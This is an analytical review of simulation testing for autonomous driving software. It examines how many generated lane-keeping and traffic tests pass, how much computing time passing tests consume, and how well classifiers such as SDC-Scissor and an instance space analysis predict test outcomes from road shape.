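Most valid tests passed in all 18 cases, and more than 80% passed in 17 of them, even though every tool was built to find failures. Spirale, a search-based generator, needed more than 400 valid roads to find one failure of BeamNG.AI. The exception was OptAngle's tests of BeamNG.AI, where almost half of the roads made the car leave the lane. OptAngle builds a road from short segments of fixed length and searches over the angles between them. Only about one in 80 of its roads made Dave-2 leave the lane.

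CRAG took part in both years. It chooses a rough plan for a road from combinations of lengths and curvatures. The 2024 version then searches for an exact shape within that plan. Its failure share for BeamNG.AI fell from 16% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, while for Dave-2 it rose from 5% to 8%. The organisers changed neither the agents nor the simulator version, so these differences come from the new version of the tool and from chance.

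The published results of the earlier contests are less complete. In 2021, Panichella and colleagues reported the number of valid tests for each tool but showed the failures mostly in a plot. They wrote that three of the five tools, Deeper, GABExplore and Swat, averaged fewer than two failures in two hours. These tools ran 153, 116 and 144 valid tests respectively, so more than 98% of their valid tests passed. In a second set-up, the car had no speed limit and failed only if more than 95% of it was outside the lane. The same three tools averaged fewer than three failures in five hours, out of 340 to 391 valid tests, so more than 99% passed.

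The other two tools of 2021, Frenetic and GABExploit, found at least ten times as many failures. Frenetic did so consistently, but GABExploit, a genetic algorithm that concentrates on whatever has already worked, found more than 84 failures in some runs and none in others. A typical two-hour run had about 136 valid tests, so the share of its tests that failed could be zero or well over half, depending on luck, and an average over runs would describe neither outcome.

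*WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) describes the second contest, which introduced Dave-2 alongside BeamNG.AI. The organisers published failures only as a plot, so exact shares are not available. With BeamNG.AI, WOGAN produced the most valid roads, 1,146 on average, and caused the most failures. It did not win, because many of its failures were alike. AmbieGen, the tool by Humeniuk and colleagues, had the highest final score for both agents.

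### Complete driving systems

Fewer usable counts are available for tests in traffic, and the results are harder to compare. Amini and colleagues' single runs of randomly generated scenes imply that BeamNG's driver passed about 76% of its lane-keeping tests in the small town and CARLA's autopilot about 80%. Both figures are uncertain, the first because many verdicts changed between runs and the second because it conflicts with the repeated runs.

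The largest count for guided search comes from Huai and colleagues. Apollo passed at least 92.6% of scenoRITA's 75,900 scenes, a lower bound that assumes each violation occurred in a different scene. If only collisions count as failures, it passed at least 99.8%. Apollo passed 67% of AV-Fuzzer's scenes by that tool's own count, or 100% if we exclude the collisions that the researchers did not blame on Apollo.

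Random scenes thus had a higher failure share than most guided ones, but the systems, simulators and oracles all differed, so this does not mean that random generation works better. ScenoRITA's simulator also moves the car exactly as Apollo planned, which rules out failures caused by skidding or bad steering by the controller. Such failures dominate lane-keeping tests in BeamNG. The counts do show that most tests can pass even when the road is not empty.

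### Why the shares differ

The contests show the generator's effect most clearly, because everything else stays the same. In 2023, the share of tests that BeamNG.AI failed ranged from 0.2% with Spirale to 16% with CRAG, a factor of about 70.

The lane-keeping data do not support a simple rule that guided search produces a higher failure share than random generation, even though guided search learns from earlier drives. Swat, from the 2021 contest, joins road pieces at random and does no search. AsFault, which inspired Swat, also joins pieces at random when its genetic algorithm is switched off. BeamNG.AI drove the roads of both and failed fewer than 2% of Swat's tests but between 26% and 96% of AsFault's. Khatiri and colleagues call unsafe scenarios "an exception" in random generation, which is true of Swat's roads and of Driver.AI's results but not of BeamNG.AI on AsFault roads.

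A likely reason for this gap is the length of the roads. No two points on the contest map are more than 283 metres apart. In the SDC-Scissor data, the start and the goal are up to 490 metres apart and the longest route is 3.3 kilometres, so at least some of those roads needed a much bigger map. A longer road gives the car more chances to fail, and a single failure is enough to fail the whole test. Khatiri and colleagues also counted by road segment. At its moderate setting, BeamNG.AI failed on 3.4% of the segments, even though it failed 45% of the drives, because a road had about 13 segments on average. If every segment independently carried a 3.4% risk, a road with 5 segments would fail 16% of the time and a road with 20 segments 50% of the time:

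1 − (1 − 0.034)⁵ ≈ 0.16 and 1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

In SensoDat the relation is reversed. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between road length and failure, so shorter roads failed more often, and the failing roads had fewer left turns. The typical failing road in their analysis has a long straight, where the car picks up speed, followed by a sharp bend, where it has to steer abruptly. Roads with more curves are not necessarily harder. The car coped with a road that was one continuous curve and with another that had one curve after the next, presumably because it never got fast enough to slide.

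Both findings can be true. Adding segments to a road raises the risk of failure if the segments stay the same, but a generator that searches for failures may find that a short road with one difficult bend is enough to cause one. The correlation also comes from pooled collections with different generators and settings, and from the subset whose selection is unclear. Road length may partly reflect some other difference between the collections.

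The rules for valid roads limit how hard a test can be. The sharpest bends in the SDC-Scissor data have a radius of 2 metres, and an ordinary car needs a turning radius of about 5 metres. If the radius refers to the line the car is supposed to follow, no software could have kept the car in its lane on those bends. A stricter validity check would remove such roads and lower the share of tests that fail without any change to the software.

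Low speed is probably the main reason Dave-2 failed so rarely. In the same bend, a car needs only about an eighth as much grip at 25 km/h as at 70 km/h. At the lower speed it will hardly ever slide, so most of Dave-2's failures must come from bad steering. Bad steering seemed likely because the organisers trained the network only on images from drives in which the car stayed in its lane, so it had no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Even so, and despite the much stricter oracle, eight of the nine tools in the table had a lower failure share with Dave-2 than with BeamNG.AI. Because the two agents differ in design as well as speed, the contest results do not isolate the effect of speed.

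RoadSign is the only tool that found more failures against Dave-2 than against the other agent, with 2.4 compared with 1.8. It favours road features that its makers expect to cause trouble, but the numbers are too small to support further conclusions. When the agent changed to Dave-2, OptAngle's failure share fell from 46% to 1%, while CRAG's fell only from 14% to 8%. A generator that finds many failures in one agent can find almost none in another, so OptAngle's failure share is meaningful only for a named agent.

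A higher tolerance in the oracle increases the share of tests that reveal no fault, but none of the studies above reports by how much when only the tolerance changes. The datasets and contests used tolerances from 0.1 to 0.95, and other settings varied too. The two set-ups of 2021, for example, differed in tolerance, speed limit and running time. SensoDat includes the car's position throughout every drive, so anyone could recompute its 32,580 verdicts at a tolerance of 0.85 and compare the result with the contests.

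### "Most" or "many"?

The original SDC-Scissor paper says that "most" generated tests contribute little, while its successor says "many". If contributing little means passing, "most" is correct for every row of the two tables above except the reckless driver on AsFault roads. The strongest evidence for "most" is that it holds even for tools designed to make the car fail.

However, the claim that most generated tests reveal no fault did not hold for much of the data behind SDC-Scissor. Of the 8,545 AsFault tests with BeamNG.AI, which are the older part of the dataset, only 4,035 (47%) passed. Birchler and colleagues later added the Frenetic roads. Including those roads raises the passing share to 60%, and including Driver.AI's drives instead raises it to 61%. Whether "most" was true therefore depended on which agents and roads the researchers included. "Many" is accurate in either case, so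 the change of wording was justified.

The passing share varied from 4% to 99.9% across these studies, so a developer cannot use any of these percentages to predict the share for a new driving agent. The developer could estimate it to within five percentage points by running a random sample of 400 drives from the intended generator.

The claim that most tests reveal no *new* fault is easier to defend than the claim that most reveal no fault. Many failing tests resemble earlier ones, so the share of tests that reveal something new about a defect must be smaller than the share that fail. Biagiola and Klikovits sorted all failures of BeamNG.AI into groups with similar roads and similar driving. OptAngle had the fewest passing tests, but its 167 failures in an average run covered 15% of the groups, the lowest share of any tool. AmbieGenVAE's 49 failures covered 26%. The reckless driver on AsFault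 roads is probably a more extreme case. It failed 1,655 tests, but the setting that makes it cut corners may well explain nearly all of those failures.

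## How much computing time do uninformative tests use?

When few tests fail, nearly all the computing time goes to tests that pass. Khatiri and colleagues drew lane-keeping tests at random from pools with known results until ten had failed. Passing tests used 95% of the simulation time in a pool where 5% of the tests fail, and 33% in a pool where 70% fail.

### From a failure share to a number of tests

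If each test independently fails with probability p, a tester needs 1/p tests on average to find one failure and k/p tests to find k failures. On average, k(1 − p)/p of those k/p tests pass. The number of tests needed to find k failures has a standard deviation of √(k(1 − p))/p across campaigns. The table gives the results for ten failures, next to the numbers Khatiri and colleagues measured.

| Failure share p | Tests needed, k/p | Passing tests among them | Standard deviation | Measured |
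|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 62 | 171 |
| 30% | 33 | 23 | 9 | 35 |
| 70% | 14 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The formula fits well at 30% and 70%, but at 5% the measured number is lower than expected. The paper describes its figures as averages over 30 repetitions, but all of them are whole or half numbers, so they are probably medians. The expected median at 5% is about 193, which would explain part of the gap, and chance could account for the rest.

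The computing time needed to find failures rises steeply as they become rarer. At a failure share of 1%, finding ten failures takes 1,000 tests. Spirale, a generator from the 2023 contest, would need over 4,000 valid roads to make BeamNG.AI fail ten times. Finding ten distinct faults would take even longer.

### From tests to hours

Khatiri and colleagues ran their newer set of 3,559 lane-keeping tests in 12 hours and 17 minutes, an average of 12.4 seconds per test. The longest took 21.4 seconds. The 2,225 tests that passed used about 7 hours and 40 minutes of the total, if they took as long on average as the others.

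They probably took longer. A passing test lasts until the car reaches the end of the road, while a simulator can stop a failing test as soon as the car leaves its lane. In the random draws from the test pools, a passing test took about 50 seconds and a failing one about 38. The same two durations follow from a separate six-hour run, in which random testing spent 64% of its time on passing tests although only 59% of the tests passed. (The order can reverse if failing means never reaching the goal, because a car that gets stuck may keep the simulator busy until a time limit.)

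These durations are about four times the 12.4 seconds of the newer set, and the paper does not explain the difference. The roads and the simulator version had changed, and the lower figure may exclude scene loading. In the 2023 contest, the tools completed one valid drive by BeamNG.AI every 27 to 49 seconds, including the time to generate roads.

Estimates of the time saved depend on the assumed duration of a test. Khatiri and colleagues estimate that skipping 549 passing tests saves more than 200 minutes, using another duration, "around 24 seconds" per test. The saving would be 114 minutes at 12.4 seconds per test and 458 minutes at 50 seconds.

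*SensoDat* must have taken much longer to produce. *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, by Aryan, Starace and colleagues, reports times for randomly ordered suites of SensoDat tests that imply about 56 seconds per test. At that rate, the dataset's 32,580 tests would have taken about 510 hours, including about 310 hours for the tests that passed.

Complete driving systems have a wider range of test durations. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran more than 27,000 simulations in about 480 hours on one machine, or roughly one a minute. They used CARLA to test Autoware Mini, a small version of an open-source driving system, and BeamNG.tech to test FrenetiX, a motion planner that drives a research van in Munich. The table gives averages over six runs of a guided search that used only these detailed simulators. Its last column assumes that passing and failing tests took equally long.

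| Test scene | Time limit | Tests run | Failed | Time per test | Time on passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crosses | 3 h | 360 | 76 | 30 s | 2.4 h |
| Autoware Mini, car cuts in | 2.5 h | 320 | 129 | 28 s | 1.5 h |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 h | 70 | 16 | 320 s | 4.6 h |

The time per test includes the search's own overhead. For FrenetiX, each test took four to six minutes, so six hours were enough for only 60 to 90 tests.

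Adding traffic to a scene increases the time needed to simulate it but hardly affects the time needed to create it. *VAST* (2026) describes tools for testing driving systems that also receive data from other vehicles and live maps. It reports that creating a scene with up to 16 other vehicles took less than a tenth of a second, while simulation time grew with the number of vehicles.

### When does a filter pay?

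A filter is a program that screens generated tests and passes on only those it expects to fail. Whether it saves time depends on six quantities:

- t, the mean time to run a test;
- p, the failure share without a filter;
- q, the filter's precision;
- r, its recall;
- g, the time to generate and screen one candidate;
- T, the time to set the filter up, spread over F failures found.

For every failure found, the tester runs 1/q of the tests that the filter flagged. A candidate has a probability p·r of being a failing test that the filter flags, so the tester also has to generate and screen 1/(p·r) candidates. Adding the set-up time gives

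cost per failure with a filter = t/q + g/(p·r) + T/F

cost per failure without a filter = t/p

(The second line leaves out the time for generating tests, which is usually small.)

Two examples use rates that Khatiri and colleagues measured, one for their logistic regression model for BeamNG.AI at its moderate setting and one for a decision tree for Driver.AI. In both, a test takes 45 seconds and a candidate takes 3 seconds, about what the six-hour run implies for BeamNG.AI. Set-up time is counted as zero for now.

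| | BeamNG.AI, logistic regression | Driver.AI, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Failure share p | 0.41 | 0.186 |
| Precision q | 0.65 | 0.195 |
| Recall r | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Running flagged tests, t/q | 69 s | 231 s |
| Generating and screening, g/(p·r) | 9 s | 25 s |
| **Cost per failure with filter** | **78 s** | **256 s** |
| **Cost per failure without filter** | **110 s** | **242 s** |

The first filter cuts the computing time needed to find each failure by 29%. The second increases it by 6%, because the tests it flags fail only slightly more often than tests picked at random, and screening takes more time than it saves.

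Ignoring set-up costs, a filter pays only if the tests are long enough:

t > g / (r·(1 − p/q))

The threshold is about 10 seconds for the first filter and 100 seconds for the second. Even the first filter would save only about 7% on the newer dataset, where a test takes 12.4 seconds. A FrenetiX test takes minutes, so three seconds of screening would add very little to it.

A filter can reduce only the time spent on passing tests, since the tester has to run the failing ones anyway. If passing tests take longer than average, the formula therefore slightly understates the saving. A filter can save the most when few tests fail. A perfect filter would cut the number of tests needed to find ten failures from 14 to 10 if 70% of tests fail, and from 200 to 10 if 5% fail.

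### Training data can cost more than the filter saves

Training a filter requires simulating tests first, to get examples that pass and fail. Khatiri and colleagues trained the first filter above on 5,643 tests, which would take 71 hours to run at 45 seconds each. The filter saves 32 seconds per failure found, so testing with it would have to find about 8,000 failures to save that much time, which would take some 174 hours. Faster tests would not reduce the number of failures needed, because they would shrink the saving per failure by at least the same proportion as the time spent on training tests.

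Another model started with only 60 tests and was retrained as new results came in. Running those 60 tests takes 45 minutes, and the model would save that much time after about 100 failures, even though its recall was only 0.59.

Khatiri and colleagues leave set-up time out of their comparison with random testing, but they acknowledge that it is "very high" and is recovered only over a long period of testing. They estimate it at about a week of one researcher's work, mostly to program the road measurements that the model uses, plus 158 seconds to compute them. Fitting the model took less than a second. These figures exclude the hours of simulation that produced the pass and fail labels.

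*ICST Tool Competition 2025* gave each tool the results for 80% of a test suite and had it choose tests from the other 20%. The best tool needed 65 seconds of simulation per failing test, compared with 156 for random selection, and took about a second to choose. These figures leave out the time needed to produce the results each tool was given. A tester who had to produce them would lose time overall, because running 80% of a suite takes about four times as long as running all of the remaining 20%.

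Labels take no extra computing time if the tester would have run the tests anyway. For example, a tester might run 500 random tests on the current software, investigate the failures, and then train a filter on the results to choose later tests. Those 500 tests took the usual time of t/p per failure found, so T is zero apart from the work of building the filter. Labelling does add computing time when the labelled tests have no other use, such as when they only reproduce known failures. Researchers can avoid this by using public datasets like *SensoDat*, but a developer with a different driving agent would have to obtain new labels.

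Sorokin and colleagues included set-up time for their own method, which sends some tests to a faster, simpler simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six three-hour campaigns with the pedestrian scene, this raised the time per failure found from 44 to 62 seconds. A rival method, which replaces some simulations with a learned model's predictions, took 99 seconds per failure, including training time.

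The result depends on reusing the training data. One campaign found about 247 failures, so counting all 7.4 hours towards it would raise the computing time to 152 seconds per failure. Running everything in the detailed simulator took 142 seconds per failure and needed no training. The method is therefore slightly slower if the tester runs a single campaign, but faster overall if the tester runs two or more.

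### Repeated runs

Developers rerun tests after software changes, so a test suite uses computing time repeatedly. A suite of 1,000 drives at 45 seconds each takes 12.5 hours on one machine. Running it after each of five changes a day would occupy nearly three machines around the clock.

Most of these runs reveal nothing new. If one test in 1,000 passed before a change but fails after it, finding ten such tests takes 10,000 drives on average, or 125 hours. A filter is more worthwhile when tests are repeated, because its set-up time is spread over many versions of the software. However, a change in how the car drives can make the old labels wrong, and relabelling adds to T.

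Developers can add hardware or run fewer simulations, and *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) calls the second option more efficient. Running tests in parallel gives results sooner but doesn't reduce the total computing time. Extra hardware also doesn't make it practical to test every combination of settings. The FrenetiX search varied ten settings of the scene, such as the number of lanes and the speed of other vehicles. Testing every combination of five values per setting would require 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, tests. At 320 seconds per test, that is 99 years on one machine, or more than a month on 1,000 machines.

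### Hardware, licences and people

Researchers can do this work on ordinary computers. Khatiri and colleagues used a desktop with a gaming graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 1070. Sorokin and colleagues used a single RTX 4090, which is much faster. The studies give hardly any prices, and none of those discussed here gives the price of a simulator licence.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on the kind of small computer that a car would carry. *FaultGene* (2026) estimates that the equipment, including a workstation for the simulator, costs less than $5,000. A test car costs more than $50,000 before insurance, maintenance and safety staff.

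The same paper estimates that 1,000 test runs with 20 types of deliberately introduced malfunction take 440 hours. Preparing the malfunctions by hand takes 240 of those hours, and running the tests takes the other 200, or 12 minutes per run. The paper's method uses a language model to prepare the malfunctions in 10 minutes per type, which reduces the total to 203 hours. It does not reduce the time spent running tests, including those that pass.

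This computing time can be cheap. If the $5,000 set-up runs without a break for three years, the hardware costs about 19 cents an hour, or about 4 cents for a 12-minute test. The 1,000 runs would therefore cost about $38. Electricity, licences and staff would add to that, and a company that runs millions of tests would pay far more in total. But for a small team, the main drawback of tests that pass is probably the wait for results.

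Writing a test by hand takes much longer than generating and running one. The software company AICAS, which makes a platform for cars, told Khatiri and colleagues that its staff needed one to two days to write the input signals for 10 to 15 tests. With eight-hour days, that is about half an hour to an hour and a half per test. Converting a generated test into the same kind of signals took 15 milliseconds. A generated test that passes and turns out to be uninformative has used less than a minute of computing time. However, building and trying out the connection to AICAS's equipment took about five months.

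Failing tests, by contrast, need a person to look at them, and some are spurious. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods for generating critical scenes ignore what the car can physically do, including how hard it can brake. The resulting tests can be impossible to pass, so the car gets an "unjustified rejection". Spurious failures can take a lot of work to review. AV-Fuzzer produced 190 collisions with Apollo in 12 hours of simulation, and the researchers blamed none of them on Apollo. If an engineer needed ten minutes to review each collision, the reviews would take about 32 hours.

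More generally, if a failing test takes machine time c to find and engineer time e to examine, and a fraction v of failing tests are genuine, each genuine failure takes (c + e)/v. Suppose c is the 110 seconds from the unfiltered example above, e is ten minutes, and v is 25%, the share of genuine failures that Cui and colleagues found among failures and artefacts in generated traffic. Each genuine failure then takes 47 minutes, of which 40 are the engineer's. In this case, halving the number of spurious failures would save far more time than skipping every passing test. A generator whose tests fail more often may therefore take more time per genuine failure if many of its failures are spurious.

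### How much simulation do developers run?

Companies that operate driverless vehicles report running very large numbers of tests. The trucking company Aurora (2026) announced in February 2026 that it had run more than four million tests before approving its latest software release, the fourth since April 2025. Amazon's *AUMOVIO and AWS Join Forces to Transform Autonomous Driving Development*, from January 2026, says Aurora's driving system "passed 4.5 million tests" in preparation for driverless operation.

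Many of these tests may not be simulated drives. Aurora reports running millions of virtual tests a day in its undated article *Virtual Testing the Invisible Accelerator*, but that count includes checks of individual pieces of code and of the perception software, which can be much faster than simulated drives. If all four million tests before the release had been 30-second drives, they would have taken about 33,000 hours, or a day on 1,400 machines.

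In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and "billions of miles" in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, each billion miles amounts to 33 million hours of driving. Efficiency matters to the company because it simulates so much driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large models that generate realistic scenes, and smaller versions that run most of the simulations with less computing power.

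These statements show that developers simulate on a much larger scale than researchers do. They don't give the share of tests that passed or the cost of running them, so they don't show how much of that computing goes to uninformative tests.

Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner and one of Li's co-authors, rejects such totals as evidence of safety. In an interview by 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A Conversation with the Turing Award Winner Sifakis"), he responded to American companies' claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He said that such a figure means nothing unless the company relates it to real driving and discloses the weather, the traffic and the car's configuration. Sifakis has an interest in the matter because he advises a Chinese robotaxi operator. But the same information would be needed to judge how many of those miles were worth simulating.

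## Can a passing test be recognised before it is run?

On most of the published datasets, programs given only a road's shape can predict better than chance whether a test will pass. But their scores vary widely, and many are hardly better than those of a rule that ignores the road. In the SDC-Scissor study by Birchler and colleagues, F1 scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.96.

### How SDC-Scissor makes a prediction

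SDC-Scissor works in four steps:

1. It generates roads, runs them in the simulator and labels each one as a pass or a fail.
2. It computes 16 features from the shape of each road.
3. It trains several standard classifiers on the features and labels, and tests them on roads that it held back from training.
4. It applies the best classifier to new roads, so the tester can run only those that it predicts will fail.

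| Feature | Range in the data |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from start to goal | 0–490 m |
| Length of the road | 51–3,318 m |
| Number of left turns, right turns and straights | up to 18, 17 and 11 |
| Sum of all turn angles | 105–6,420° |
| Turn angle: minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation | single turns of 15–345° |
| Turn radius: the same five statistics | single turns of 2–47 m |

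None of these features records the order of the bends and straights. A road with a hairpin followed by a long straight can have the same 16 values as one with the straight first.

The classifiers are standard methods. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight learned from the labelled tests, adds the results to get z, and converts z into a probability of failure, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the sharpest bend has a radius below 10 metres. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Naive Bayes treats each feature as independent evidence. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates passing from failing tests by the widest margin.

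When one outcome is rare, a classifier can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the other. Khatiri and colleagues therefore duplicated random examples of the rarer outcome in the training data until both outcomes were equally common. They left the test data unbalanced, which is right because a tester's own pool of tests will be unbalanced too.

### Compared with "every test fails"

A rule that predicts failure for every test has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of tests that fail. The table compares this score with that of the best classifier on each dataset. The researchers trained each classifier on 80% of the tests and used it to predict the results of the other 20%. The last row comes from Khatiri and colleagues.

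| Roads and driver | Failure share | Best classifier | Its precision | Its F1 | F1 of "every test fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenetic, cautious | 28% | Logistic regression | 40% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Frenetic, moderate | 34% | Naive Bayes | 40% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Frenetic, reckless | 34% | Naive Bayes | 35% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AsFault, cautious | 26% | Logistic regression | 43% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
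| AsFault, moderate | 45% | Logistic regression | 65% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| AsFault, reckless | 96% | Naive Bayes | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| AsFault, Driver.AI | 19% | Logistic regression | 23% | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The headline score of 0.96 is not evidence of skill, because the rule scores 0.98 without using any information about the road. With the reckless driver on Frenetic roads, naive Bayes had a recall of 100% and a precision close to the share of tests that failed, so it had apparently learned to predict failure for nearly every test. The gains are clearest for the cautious and moderate drivers on AsFault roads.

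A classifier can also have a low F1 even if it has some skill. A random forest had the lowest F1, 0.35, on the Frenetic roads with the moderate driver. That is well below the rule's 0.51, but 41% of the tests the forest flagged did fail, compared with 34% of all tests. Its F1 was low because it flagged only about a quarter of the tests and so missed most of the failures. Comparing precision with the share of all tests that fail is a fairer check of whether a classifier has learned anything.

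Even the classifiers for the reckless driver on AsFault roads could partly distinguish passing tests from failing ones. Their published precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 331 failing and 15 passing tests. The random forest recognised 14 of the 15 passing tests, which would be very unlikely by chance, but it also labelled 24 failing tests as passing. Even a fairly good classifier is of little use when almost every test fails. A tester who skipped all 38 tests labelled as passing would have skipped more failures than passes.

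For the moderate driver on AsFault roads, the table above gives a precision of 65%, where Khatiri and colleagues report 78%. Their columns for passing and failing tests were probably swapped in this case. The precision and recall they report for both outcomes imply that 55% of the test set failed, but 55% is the share that passed in their dataset. The same calculation gives the right share for the other drivers. The F1 score is 0.71 either way. A six-hour run on freshly generated roads, where about 41% of randomly chosen tests failed, supports the correction because its precision was also 65%.

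### A different driver needs a different model

Predictions for Driver.AI, the careful planner, were barely better than chance. Khatiri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of failures in the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because failures were also fairly rare for BeamNG.AI's cautious setting, yet the tests that logistic regression flagged there failed 1.6 times as often as average, compared with 1.2 times for Driver.AI. Another likely reason is Driver.AI's speed formula, which already slows the car for tight bends. The smallest radius on the road was the best single predictor of BeamNG.AI's failures.

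The researchers also trained classifiers on one agent and tested them on the other, using the same roads for both. The table shows the average accuracy (the fraction of correct predictions) of four classifiers.

| Trained on | Tested on BeamNG.AI, moderate | Tested on Driver.AI |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 68% | 48% |
| Driver.AI | 42% | 49% |

They concluded that knowledge does not transfer between agents. But an accuracy of 42% is strange, because a coin toss would get 50%. Both agents drive the same car on the same roads, so they would probably find similar roads difficult. The swapped labels could explain the result. If the labels were swapped in the data and not just in the printed table, the classifiers trained on Driver.AI were scored against reversed verdicts. Their true accuracy on BeamNG.AI would then be about 58%, and the accuracy in the other direction would be about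 52%. In that case, transfer would be weak but not worse than chance.

BeamNG.AI failed on 45% of these roads and Driver.AI on 19%, so their results must differ on at least 26% of them. A model given only the road makes the same prediction for both agents, so it is wrong about one of them on every road where their results differ. Its average accuracy across the two agents therefore cannot exceed 87%. To do better, a model would also need information about the driver.

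### Is there a ceiling on what a road can reveal?

Khatiri and colleagues then tried to improve the predictions with new features and different settings. They added two features based on the area between the road and the straight lines joining the ends of its segments, which is larger for curvier roads, and tried more than 700 combinations of classifier settings. Naive Bayes did best, with an average F1 of 0.60, and a decision tree was close behind. They concluded that features available before a run can predict its outcome only up to a limit, and suggested adding measurements taken during the run.

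The 0.60 is not comparable with the scores above because it averages two F1 scores, one for predicting passes and one for predicting failures, weighted by how common each outcome is. Naive Bayes scored 0.71 on passes and 0.41 on failures. The weights are consistent with the newer set of 3,559 tests, in which 37% failed, so predicting that every test fails would have scored 0.55 on failures. The tuned gradient-boosting model averaged 0.48 even though it predicted that every test would pass.

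The decision tree appears to do much better on failing tests, with an F1 of 0.70, but its labels also seem to be swapped. The paper reports that the two best models correctly identified 1,677 and 1,650 failing tests. The newer set has only 1,334 failing tests, so those counts must be of passing tests.

Scores above 0.60 may be possible, even though the search ended there. In the same study, untuned logistic regression scored about 0.71 on both outcomes for the older AsFault roads. A low ceiling is also doubtful because only 1% to 5% of these tests were flaky, so for a given car, agent and simulator, the exact course of the road almost always determines the verdict. If there is a ceiling, it comes from summarising the road in a few numbers, because roads with the same summary can have different outcomes.

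### The instance space analysis

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues reported much better results in 2026. They used instance space analysis, which places tests on a two-dimensional map so that passing and failing tests lie apart. They started with 6,122 tests from *SensoDat* and 200 features for each test. Nineteen features described the road, and the other 181 came from the car's sensors during the drive.

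They first discarded every feature whose correlation with the outcome was weaker than 0.3, which left 16. They then grouped features that were strongly correlated with each other and formed sets with one feature from each group. They kept the set that gave a random forest the lowest prediction error. It had ten features. The five road features were length, curviness and three statistics on turn angles. The five driving features described steering, the car's height above the ground and the activity of its electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid.

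Finally, the researchers drew the map. Each test's two coordinates are weighted sums of its ten features, with weights chosen so that the coordinates reproduce both the features and the outcome as closely as possible. The map is for people to look at. To predict outcomes, they trained classifiers directly on the selected features, using 80% of the tests. The best classifier was again a random forest.

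| Random forest trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road features only | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Driving data only | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.783 |
| Both | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.936 |

Half of the tests failed, so "every test fails" would score 0.667. The road features alone therefore did far better than a rule without skill, and far better than the supposed ceiling of 0.60. (The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have selected the features using all 6,122 tests, including those on which they later tested the classifiers.)

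For choosing which new tests to run, the relevant score is 0.889, because the score of 0.936 depends on driving data. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their models can predict outcomes without running the tests, but they also define driving data as available "only during or after" a run. A tester who has the driving data already has the verdict. Some of the data may also describe the failure, since a car that slides out of its lane will probably have triggered its stability control. A developer who changes the software has both driving data and verdicts from the previous version, but the researchers did not check whether the driving data add anything to the old verdicts.

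That score also depends on the even split between passing and failing tests. Precision falls when failures are rarer, even if the classifier treats each road exactly as before. If r is the recall and f is the fraction of passing tests that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If half the tests fail (p = 0.5), a recall r of 0.869 and a precision of 0.911 give a false-positive rate f of 0.085. The study's account of how it sampled SensoDat implies that 9.4% of tests fail. At that share, 94 of 1,000 tests would fail. With r and f unchanged, the classifier would flag 82 of those 94, along with 77 of the 906 passing tests. Its precision would be 82/159, or about 52%, and its F1 would fall to 0.65.

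Khatiri and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when they applied one logistic regression model to pools of tests with different failure shares. In a pool where 70% of tests failed, 88% of the tests the model selected were failures. In a pool where 5% failed, the figure was 13%. The model was about equally good in both cases. It identified 85% of the failing tests in the first pool and 80% in the second, and wrongly flagged nearly a third of the passing tests each time.

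The objection is less serious for SensoDat as a whole, because about 39% of its tests are labelled as failures, and at that share the precision would be 87%. But most generators in the contests produced far fewer failures. If 1% of tests failed, the precision would be only 9%, though still nine times as good as picking at random.

These results are much better than SDC-Scissor's, mainly, it seems, because of the data, particularly the road length feature. The even split does not explain the difference, because on an evenly split set SDC-Scissor's logistic regression for the moderate driver on Frenetic roads would have an F1 of about 0.61, compared with 0.889 here.

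### Do long roads fail more often, or short ones?

Khatiri and colleagues expected tests on longer roads to fail more often, so they tried a simple rule that picks the tests with the longest roads in the pool. Of these, 60% failed, compared with 42.6% of tests picked at random. This conflicts with the results of Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.71 between road length and failure.

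Both studies measured length with SDC-Scissor's program, which measures the planned road from start to goal, so the way they measured length does not explain the conflict. If one study had used the distance the car drove, failing tests would look short simply because the simulator stops when the car leaves its lane.

The evidence that tests on long roads fail more often is very thin. In that comparison, the percentages for the long-road rule and the classifiers are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each method picked just ten tests. If so, the rule found six failures. If each test had a 42.6% chance of failing, ten random picks would include six or more failures about one time in five.

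The opposite finding rests on 6,122 tests, but its correlation of −0.71 between road length and failure is suspiciously strong. If road lengths follow a bell curve of the same width among passing and failing tests, that correlation puts the two average lengths two standard deviations apart. Predicting failure for every road below a certain length would then be right about 84% of the time. The random forest, which used all five road features, was right about 89% of the time, so length may account for most of its success.

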